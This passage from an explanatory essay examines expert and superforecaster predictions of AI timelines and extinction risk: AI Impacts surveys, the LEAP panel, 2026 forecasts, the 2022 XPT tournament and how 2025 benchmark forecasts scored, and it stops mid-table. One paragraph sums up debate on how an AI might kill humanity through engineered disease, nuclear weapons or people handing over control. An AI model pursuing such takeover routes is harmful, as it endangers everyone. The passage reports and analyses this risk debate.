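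The two versions differ by 17 years, which is more than the 13-year drop between surveys that drew so much attention. The drop was still real, because even the longer of the two waits, 34 years, was shorter than the combined wait of 37 years in 2022. The surveys are therefore better evidence that expert opinion has changed than of what it currently is.

Combining thousands of answers takes two further steps. Each respondent gives only three points, so AI Impacts first fits a smooth curve to them. It uses the gamma distribution, a standard description of waiting times:

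F(t) = (1 / Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

Here F(t) is the chance that the milestone arrives within t years. The numbers k and θ set the curve's shape and how far it stretches, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. A computer finds the k and θ that bring the curve closest to the person's three points. AI Impacts then averages the curves of all N respondents:

P(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

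The headline date is the year in which P(t) reaches 50%.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that both steps involve judgement calls. Averaging gives a lot of influence to confident people. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 40% and 35%. The average is 55%, so the combined forecast makes HLMI more likely than not by 2040, although two of the three think the opposite. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), among people in the 2016 survey who named a year for a 50% chance of FAOL, the median answer was 2116, 100 years away. The combined forecast, which also included answers to questions about fixed years, was 2136.

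The choice of curve matters most for distant dates. Every gamma curve reaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent the view of a researcher who thinks FAOL may never happen. Respondents who were asked about fixed years usually gave no estimate for dates more than 50 years away, so for that half of the sample, the part of the curve near 2116 is extrapolated.

AI Impacts used a loose definition of "feasible", telling respondents that a task qualifies if one of the best-resourced labs could, if it chose to, get AI to do it within a year. Another comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* points out that this makes late forecasts easier to disprove than early ones. A late forecast is plainly wrong if a lab builds the system sooner, but an early forecast may still be right even if nobody builds it, because perhaps no lab tried.

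### The extinction questions

The most widely quoted result is about extinction risk rather than dates. In January 2024, news outlets reported in their headlines that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

That figure comes from four slightly different questions. All respondents estimated the chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each then answered one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first was about the chance that future AI advances would cause this, the second added "within the next 100 years", and the third covered only cases in which people could not control advanced AI.

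The median answer was 5% for every question except the third version, which asked about losing control of AI, where it was 10%. Yet losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. People also prefer round numbers, so a small change in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%.

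Answers also varied widely around the median of 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the first version. This is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to something as bad as extinction. Even among the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

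The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect of wording in an experiment with members of the public. Some people gave the chance of extinction as a percentage. Others first read examples of unlikely events, such as a one in 300,000 chance that lightning will kill you, and then answered in the form "1 in X". According to AI Impacts, the second group's estimates were lower by a factor of almost a million. A drop that large would turn 5% into about one in 20 million.

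Grace doubts that researchers who answered 5% really meant a tiny probability. Someone who meant one in a million but felt obliged to enter a whole number would put 0% or 1%. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and they are very unlikely to have meant one in a million. She adds that she knows of only one such experiment, and that nobody has shown the lower numbers to be more reliable. If percentages were misleading people, further thought should lower their figures, but respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher ones.

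These are good replies, but they support the researchers' 5% better than they support percentages in general. The experiment changed both the format and the examples, and a list of freak accidents may have pulled answers down just as a scale from 0 to 100 may pull them up. It does show that some people have no stable number in mind when they think about extinction. A survey can show that these people think extinction is possible, but it can hardly show whether they put the chance at one in twenty or one in twenty million.

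### Grace's replies to critics

Critics, including those in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, argued that the survey overstates the danger. Many suspect that people who worry about AI were more likely to reply.

Grace accepts that AI safety researchers probably replied more often, but argues that there were too few of them to matter. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people about $50 to take part. Of those who started the survey, 95% finished it, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. Only 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similar was the same 5%.

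She also thinks 15% is a reasonable response rate. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but it implies a rate of only about 10% for a mailing list as long as hers. A larger survey of AI researchers, published in 2025, got 4%.

AI Impacts looked up details of many people who did not reply and found some biases. Women were about two-thirds as likely as average to take part, and those who did expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. They made up only about a tenth of the people contacted, so the effect on the totals is small. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to reply. Those who did expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than others and gave higher chances of disaster, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the results more alarming.

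All this makes it unlikely that worried researchers produced the 5% median by responding in large numbers. But AI Impacts could check only the backgrounds of the people who didn't respond, not their opinions. And if people who can barely remember thinking about the subject give the same answer as everyone else, as Grace's best evidence suggests, then the answer doesn't depend on a worried minority, but it also isn't based on much study.

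Grace calls the experts' predictions "inconsistent and unreliable", and says readers should treat them as rough estimates. She still thinks they are worth having, for two reasons. First, people used to claim that nobody who worked on AI was worried about extinction, and the surveys show that this is false. Second, governments have to act on some guess about the future, so they may as well know what thousands of fairly well-informed people think. The first reason is stronger because it requires only an accurate report of opinion, and these surveys come closer to that than to an accurate forecast.

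### A panel that answers again and again

AI Impacts mostly asks new people each time, so it can rarely tell whether individuals have changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to survey the same people repeatedly. Its members include computer scientists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and the institute asks members of the public the same questions for comparison. Surveys go out in monthly "waves". The first was in summer 2025, and the eighth ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

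In both waves, the panel rated how much AI will matter by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of people stayed within one level of the answer they had given nine months earlier.

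The institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, misreported what LEAP's panel had been asked. It said the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, with AI that writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer, and a 28% chance of slow progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) quoted the actual question, which was what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened.

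The share of a panel that an expert expects to call progress "rapid" can be very different from the probability that the expert gives to rapid progress. One expert might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect people to disagree about it. This expert might predict that 23% of the panel will call it rapid, while giving rapid progress no chance. Another expert might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel would call it rapid, and otherwise expect no votes for "rapid". That expert's average prediction would also be 23%. We cannot tell from the answers which kind of expert was on the panel.

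After the complaint, the institute corrected its description, which had reported a forecast of the panel's vote as if it were the chance of the event. It had involved the panel because no official body will ever announce whether AI progress was rapid, and a vote at least gives the question an answer.

When the institute asked about AGI in spring 2026, it kept the panel as judge but asked panelists for the probability that more than half of LEAP's members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It then asked what year they expected this, assuming it happens. Under the institute's professional standard, AGI must be a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all non-physical work.

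The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, with 2050 as the median year if it happens. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

It would be easy to read this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, but the year depends on the condition. An 80% chance that it happens at all, times a 50% chance that it has happened by 2050 if so, makes about 40%. The experts' answers also give a 75% chance by 2065 on the same condition, which comes to 60% overall. Their chance of AGI therefore passes 50% in the late 2050s. (This is rough, because it multiplies medians from separate questions.)

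### The dates of autumn 2026

Some prominent forecasters now give much earlier dates. The AI Futures Project, a small group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published new forecasts in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

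Two founders of Google DeepMind are almost as bullish. Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *It's Soon* (2026). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Shane Legg puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Minimal AGI is his term for an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can.

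| Who | When | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues' respondents | Autumn 2023 | HLMI: machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Spring 2026 | AI better than strong professionals at non-physical work | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| The same panel's superforecasters | Spring 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
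| Hassabis | October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that replaces the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Legg | November 2026 | AI that can do what people typically can, mentally | Over 50% before 2028 |

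### Where the gap comes from

Definitions explain part of this spread. HLMI includes physical work, and the researchers surveyed in 2023 thought it would take 17 years before AI could wire a new house. Legg's definition of AGI doesn't require physical work. Definitions can also differ when people use the same term. In a forecasting exercise about AI progress in 2025, participants gave a median of 2030 for HLMI, but AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that HLMI there meant AI better than humans at every cognitive task.

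But definitions cannot explain the widest gap in the table. Lifland and colleagues forecast an AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. That is a harder standard than LEAP's AGI, which has to beat a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the non-physical tasks in a job, so it should be met later. Yet Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds that their standard will be met before 2028, while LEAP's experts give only about a 20% chance that the easier one will be met by 2039. If both groups used the same definition, they would disagree even more.

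The forecasts differ partly because they attach different conditions. LEAP counts AGI as having arrived only once it is on sale and most of the panel agrees that it exists, which could be some years after a lab first builds it. LEAP's experts also had to allow for a deliberate slowdown, which Lifland and colleagues set aside. These conditions explain only a small part of the two-decade gap unless LEAP's experts think a long slowdown is very likely.

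Selection, meaning who ends up in each group, is harder to measure. The best way to see its effect is to ask two groups the same question. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked staff at the AI company Anthropic and a sample of US adults whether AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. They found that 91% of the staff said yes, compared with 39% of the US adults.

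That gap reflects both selection and information, not different definitions. People who expect a great deal from AI are more likely to join an AI company, and once there they see more of what it can do. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff said that it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the public. Selection and information are also hard to separate when comparing specialists. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 researchers, found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at leading AI companies.

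LEAP offers a little evidence that selection doesn't explain everything. Its experts work on AI or study its effects, while its superforecasters qualified by forecasting other things. Yet the two groups' median dates for AGI are only three years apart, and the superforecasters' date is earlier.

New information clearly affected the November forecasts, because the same people changed their minds. In August, even the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. METR then estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November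 was below 4% under their most aggressive model.

The forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026). *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though many sceptics remain.

These changes of mind are closer to one piece of evidence than to several. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as their biggest single source of evidence, and Mowshowitz describes many of the other updates as responses to it. METR's own range was also wide, since it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If 1.3 is right and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI has made progress only about 1.2 times as fast, which would be much less reason to revise the earlier forecasts.

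Experts' dates reflect a disagreement about whether AI will speed up its own development, and how soon. In 2023 AI Impacts' median respondent gave the argument for an intelligence explosion about an even chance of being broadly correct, but only a 20% chance that global technological progress would dramatically increase in the first two years after HLMI. Lifland and colleagues think the acceleration has already begun, well before HLMI. LEAP's panel gave its dates for AGI in the spring, before METR published its estimate. If the estimate is roughly right, the panel answered without knowing the most important fact about the question, and the dates it gives next should be a good deal earlier.

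## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held from June to October 2022, superforecasters and domain experts forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, disease and climate change, and tried to change one another's minds. Unlike most surveys, the tournament paid people for accuracy and made them defend their answers to others who disagreed. Some of the questions would resolve within three years, so the institute could later check whether accuracy on those questions was related to people's longer-term forecasts.

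### Who took part and what they did

In 2021, the economist Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock could find no systematic survey of long-term risks, and many people were citing the personal estimates of one philosopher, Toby Ord. Karger, who helped run the tournament, gave this account of its origins in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Ordinary forecasting tournaments were a poor model because, as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, forecasters of existential risk get feedback slowly and near-term clues to the long-run outcome are hard to find.

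Accounts of the tournament disagree about how many of the 169 participants were superforecasters and how many were experts. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The tournament's original report gives 80 experts, which leaves 89 superforecasters. The original report must be right, because Hadshar's companion article on AI risk also gives a total of 80 superforecasters but lists 88 answering a single question. Of the 80 experts, 32 specialised in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate.

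The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 500 people applied, and analysts chose those with the most relevant backgrounds. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But Karger suspects that some very worried experts stayed away because they would rather work on reducing the risks. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong.

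The tournament had four stages:

1. Each person forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and everyone revised again.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and made final changes.

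The tournament had 59 questions, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), by the economist Matt Clancy. Every participant answered the existential risk questions and a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. The organisers spent about six months on definitions. A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" included any fall in the population to below 5,000.

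The organisers set aside funds for participants' bonuses in 2024 and 2030, calculated with a scoring rule that, like Brier's, rewards people for reporting what they believe. They also gave cash prizes for persuasive explanations, based partly on teammates' votes about whose comments were most useful. Participants wrote more than five million words in total.

### Forecasting other people's forecasts

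A bonus payable in 2100 would do little to motivate participants, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for long-run questions. Each participant gave their own forecast and also predicted the forecasts of the superforecasters and the experts. The organisers scored these predictions by how close they came to each group's actual forecasts.

If you have to predict what a group of careful, well-informed people will say about the chance of nuclear war, your best strategy is to study the evidence they will probably study and work out what they will conclude. This is also a good way to form your own forecast. The method works only if you trust the group's judgment, because if you had to predict a random passer-by's answer, you might just guess 50%.

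Karger and his colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,500 members of the public, using short-run questions whose answers they could check. They paid one group of 500 for accuracy and another for predicting what superforecasters would say, while a third group had no incentive. The two groups with incentives were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third.

That is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people take more care. It doesn't show that the method produces accurate forecasts of extinction caused by AI, because superforecasters have a record of accuracy on short-run questions but not on questions like this. If they all make the same mistake, reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting the mistake.

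People who were better at predicting others' answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people, it was 0.24%. Hadshar notes that if skill at predicting others' answers goes with accuracy, these low figures deserve extra weight.

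Skill at predicting other people's forecasts may not indicate better judgment about AI risk here. Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, but the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years, which may explain their advantage. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, so an expert who puts the risk at 0.2% will find it easier to guess that superforecasters say 0.38% than an expert who puts it at 20%, even if both know the same amount about AI.

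The tournament's headline figures are participants' own beliefs, and Karger says these earned no financial reward on the long-run questions. Other rewards in the tournament may have encouraged people to think harder, but they gave no direct incentive to answer honestly about extinction.

### The risk estimates

The table gives the median forecasts for AI from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

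| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. For a catastrophe from any cause, the medians were 20% and 9%.

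Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. Scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, so both groups had the same record to work from. The experts were more pessimistic where the groups had to rely on judgment, and the gap in percentage points was largest for AI.

People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and disease. They may think that AI would make the other dangers worse or that the world is fragile, or they may just be gloomier than other people. Karger says the data can't separate these explanations.

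Both groups expected AI to improve a great deal. Superforecasters gave a median date of 2060, and AI experts 2046, for when a single system would pass a demanding two-hour Turing test, answer specialist questions, solve job-interview programming problems and quickly learn an old Atari game. The two groups seemed to disagree much more about the economic effects. Superforecasters saw a 2.75% chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while AI experts saw a 25% chance.

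But only five AI experts answered the growth question during the tournament. When 23 answered it in a survey afterwards, their median was 5% by 2100. In the same survey, the AI experts' median was 15% for "transformative AI" by 2070, which was defined as the same event, growth above 15% in any year. An event can't be more likely by 2070 than by 2100, so at least some experts were inconsistent. Superforecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale, with 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100. As in the AI Impacts surveys, a change of wording changed the answers a lot, even among people who had just spent months on the subject.

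Members of the public gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, between the medians for experts and superforecasters. The public's estimates fell sharply after they read a list of rare events with known probabilities. Karger's team later repeated the exercise without the rarest examples, and several people chose the lowest number on the new list. They may have meant only that the risk was very small. When Karger described this in 2024, nobody had tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters.

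The roughly eightfold gap between 3% and 0.38% can change a decision. Clancy used the tournament's forecasts of biological catastrophe to study whether faster science does more good than harm, and the results depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used. But the groups agreed on which risk should get the most additional resources. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the risks, both gave AI the largest share.

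### Months of argument

Superforecasters who doubted the danger argued that it would be very hard for an AI to kill everyone. They said that millions of people live in remote places an AI would have little reason to reach, and that governments would not put a risky system in charge of anything vital. More worried participants replied that people would hand over control because it was efficient, that an AI could use engineered diseases or nuclear weapons, and that it might need to succeed only once.

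Hardly any participants changed their minds during the tournament. AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. That halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times as high, down from twelve. Karger doubts that the change is statistically robust and thinks news about AI safety could have caused it. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. This may have hidden some persuasion, although he suspects that those who left would not have moved much.

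Some of the debate was poor. Karger, who read it as it happened, remembers an expert citing Ord's estimates and a superforecaster replying that these were one philosopher's opinion, after which neither made any progress. Other exchanges were excellent. Participants have complained that online comments were a bad format for such a complicated subject, and that many people were tired by the time the two groups met.

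Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when no result will soon prove them wrong. They report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run. The first finding is weak evidence of bias, because anyone who expects the danger to arrive after 2050 would also make extreme forecasts only for later dates. The second is harder to explain without bias, because those people had spent months reading what others thought.

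Different timelines explain only a small part of the disagreement. In the survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times as high, and later work with a smaller group has looked for the reasons.

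### Scores on 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises how well participants did. The institute counts 172 questions in all, probably because it treats different dates as separate questions.

Both groups badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results that occurred on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025.

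| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and experts 0.60 million, 60 times the actual amount.

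The experts were therefore more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on these two climate questions, and they expected faster progress in every case. Specialists may simply be optimistic about technology in their own field, which makes their forecasts more accurate when the field does unexpectedly well. If so, the AI experts' better results don't show that they understood AI better. But not all specialists are optimistic about their own field, since the energy specialists in Meng and colleagues' study mostly expected too little progress.

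Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile.

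Yet the typical participant was less accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Tetlock's political experts had also done worse than similar rules decades earlier. This doesn't make simple rules a good guide to transformative AI, because a rule that assumes no change will miss every first-time event, as it would have missed the Olympiad gold.

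Taking the median of people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with individual forecasts. This gave weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but not that they beat the trend. Medians help because people's errors partly cancel. If three people predict hydrogen prices of $3, $7 and $12, the median is close to the true $7.50 although two of them are far off. But errors cancel only if people miss in different directions. Both groups' medians for hydrogen were too low, and asking more people with the same assumptions would not have corrected them.

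### What the Olympiad result is worth

To see how far one result should change anyone's mind, compare the probabilities that the two groups gave it:

likelihood ratio = 8.6% / 2.3% ≈ 3.7

Anyone who had thought the two groups equally good at forecasting AI should now favour the experts by 3.7 to one, raising the chance that they are the better guide from 50% to about 79%. Someone who had favoured the superforecasters by four to one should now think the groups about equally credible. If no AI had reached gold, the ratio would have been 97.7 to 91.4 in the superforecasters' favour, which is hardly any evidence, so the outcome could raise the experts' relative credibility much more than it could lower it.

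The likelihood ratio shows only which group did better, and both did far worse than a forecaster who had said 50%. That forecaster would have beaten the experts by a likelihood ratio of almost six to one. The Brier scores for this question, where lower is better, are 0.84 for the experts, 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

The experts also gave the actual outcome a higher probability on each of the other three benchmarks. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65 to one, but this is valid only if the results are independent. All four depended on how quickly language models improved, so someone who underestimated that in 2022 was likely to get all four wrong. The combined evidence is probably stronger than 3.7 to one but much weaker than 65 to one.

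The experts' better predictions are also evidence of only a narrow skill, forecasting AI test scores over about three years. Their 3% estimate for extinction depends on many other judgments, such as how much control people will give to AI. More recent forecasts of AI progress provide a larger test of that narrow skill, but they also cover only the next few years.

### Accuracy and long-run risk

The institute had hoped to use the short-run scores to find out whose long-run estimates to trust. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their median estimates of each risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

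The study compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their opinions about the long run, and nobody can yet check how accurate those opinions are. The results therefore don't show that short-run accuracy is unrelated to long-run accuracy. Suppose the right estimate of some risk is 1%. Good forecasters might all say something close to 1%, while bad ones say anything from 0.01% to 50%, with as many too low as too high. The two groups would have the same median, and accuracy and worry might be uncorrelated, even though skill carried over perfectly from the short run to the long run.

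Superforecasters and experts in the tournament were equally accurate on short-run questions and had months to share what they knew, yet their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight. At least one group's estimate must be far from what the evidence supports. Short-run accuracy is therefore not enough to make a long-run estimate reliable, though it may help.

Perhaps, instead, 38 questions were too few to reveal a real link. Chance affects any accuracy score, and random error weakens a correlation:

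observed correlation = true correlation × √(*a* × *b*)

Here *a* is the share of the variation in accuracy scores that reflects real skill, and *b* is the equivalent share for the risk estimates. Nobody has published *a* and *b* for this purpose, so this example uses invented values of 0.2 and 0.8. If the true correlation between skill and worry were −0.4, meaning that better forecasters tend to worry less, the observed correlation would average only −0.16. With 169 people, a correlation must be at least about 0.15 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the institute would have missed this link nearly half the time. It would almost never have missed a true correlation of −0.8.

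*a* could plausibly be as low as 0.2. Participants answered only some of the short-run questions, and questions about rare events that didn't happen barely separate good forecasters from average ones. Nearly all the participants were also much better forecasters than the public, which makes the effect of skill harder to detect. The study therefore makes a very strong link between skill and worry unlikely, but it couldn't rule out a moderate one.

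More short-run questions would help less than this suggests. Karger compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found that they made very similar short-run forecasts. If two people make the same forecasts for 2024, they get the same score, however much they disagree about 2100. He compares the problem to telling a flat line from the beginning of an exponential curve. Combining scores across subjects may also hide skill at forecasting AI, since someone who is good at that but bad at forecasting hydrogen prices gets an average score overall. But even on AI alone, Karger found that people who disagreed about future spending on computing power did not disagree much about risk.

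A better test needs questions on which the worried and the unworried disagree, and enough time to see who is right. *Long range subjective probability* describes one of the few tests to span decades, which used forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. To give forecasters a fair chance, the questions covered things that seldom change and have known causes: national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons. Even this test could not be fully scored until 2022.

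The tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and AI experts at 9%, though only five AI experts answered. If Bostrom says so, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to one, leaving the disagreement almost as it was in 2022.

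## Forecasts of AI progress scored against 2025 and 2026

Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 can already be checked. Those years were hard to predict because AI had begun to improve faster in 2024 and nobody knew whether the new pace would last.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which reported AI Impacts' first survey of researchers, in 2016, pointed out that respondents expected AI to pass many milestones within ten years, so readers could later check how reliable they had been. For example, they expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT was writing passable ones soon after its launch in late 2022.

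In the early 2020s, Metaculus ran a tournament on AI progress with cash prizes. According to an Open Philanthropy analysis, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025 the AI Digest, a website about AI's abilities, invited the public to predict where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI reports that 421 people took part, mostly after hearing about it on X or in the site's newsletter. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. The group was unusually worried about AI, with three-quarters giving more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

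| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real Python software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
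| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. Two of the five medians were almost exact, and one of the other three was too high. Some participants had an advantage, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% at about the time of the survey.

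The worst benchmark forecast was for Cybench. Many participants thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny. Others said the test was hard but did not extrapolate from the past trend in scores. Participants overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, reasoning that companies worked especially hard on that test and that scores tend to rise fast once they pass the halfway mark. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were sound and is slightly puzzled that the score stopped at 81%.

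Participants did less well on questions about the wider world. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the dangers from its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to show much, but the largest error, on weapons, has a clear cause. Participants had doubted that a model could give a novice meaningful help with such weapons.

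The participants expected more from AI than almost anyone else, yet they underestimated revenue by almost half. An outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion explains some of the error, but not most of it. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct starting figure, about $6.4 billion, would have given $19 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark results than people who expected it later. The group with later dates was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. A year of benchmark results therefore gave no reason to prefer either group's timelines.

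### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel did worse on questions about 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several of the panel's forecasts, including those he made as a member. The table combines his figures with the institute's.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
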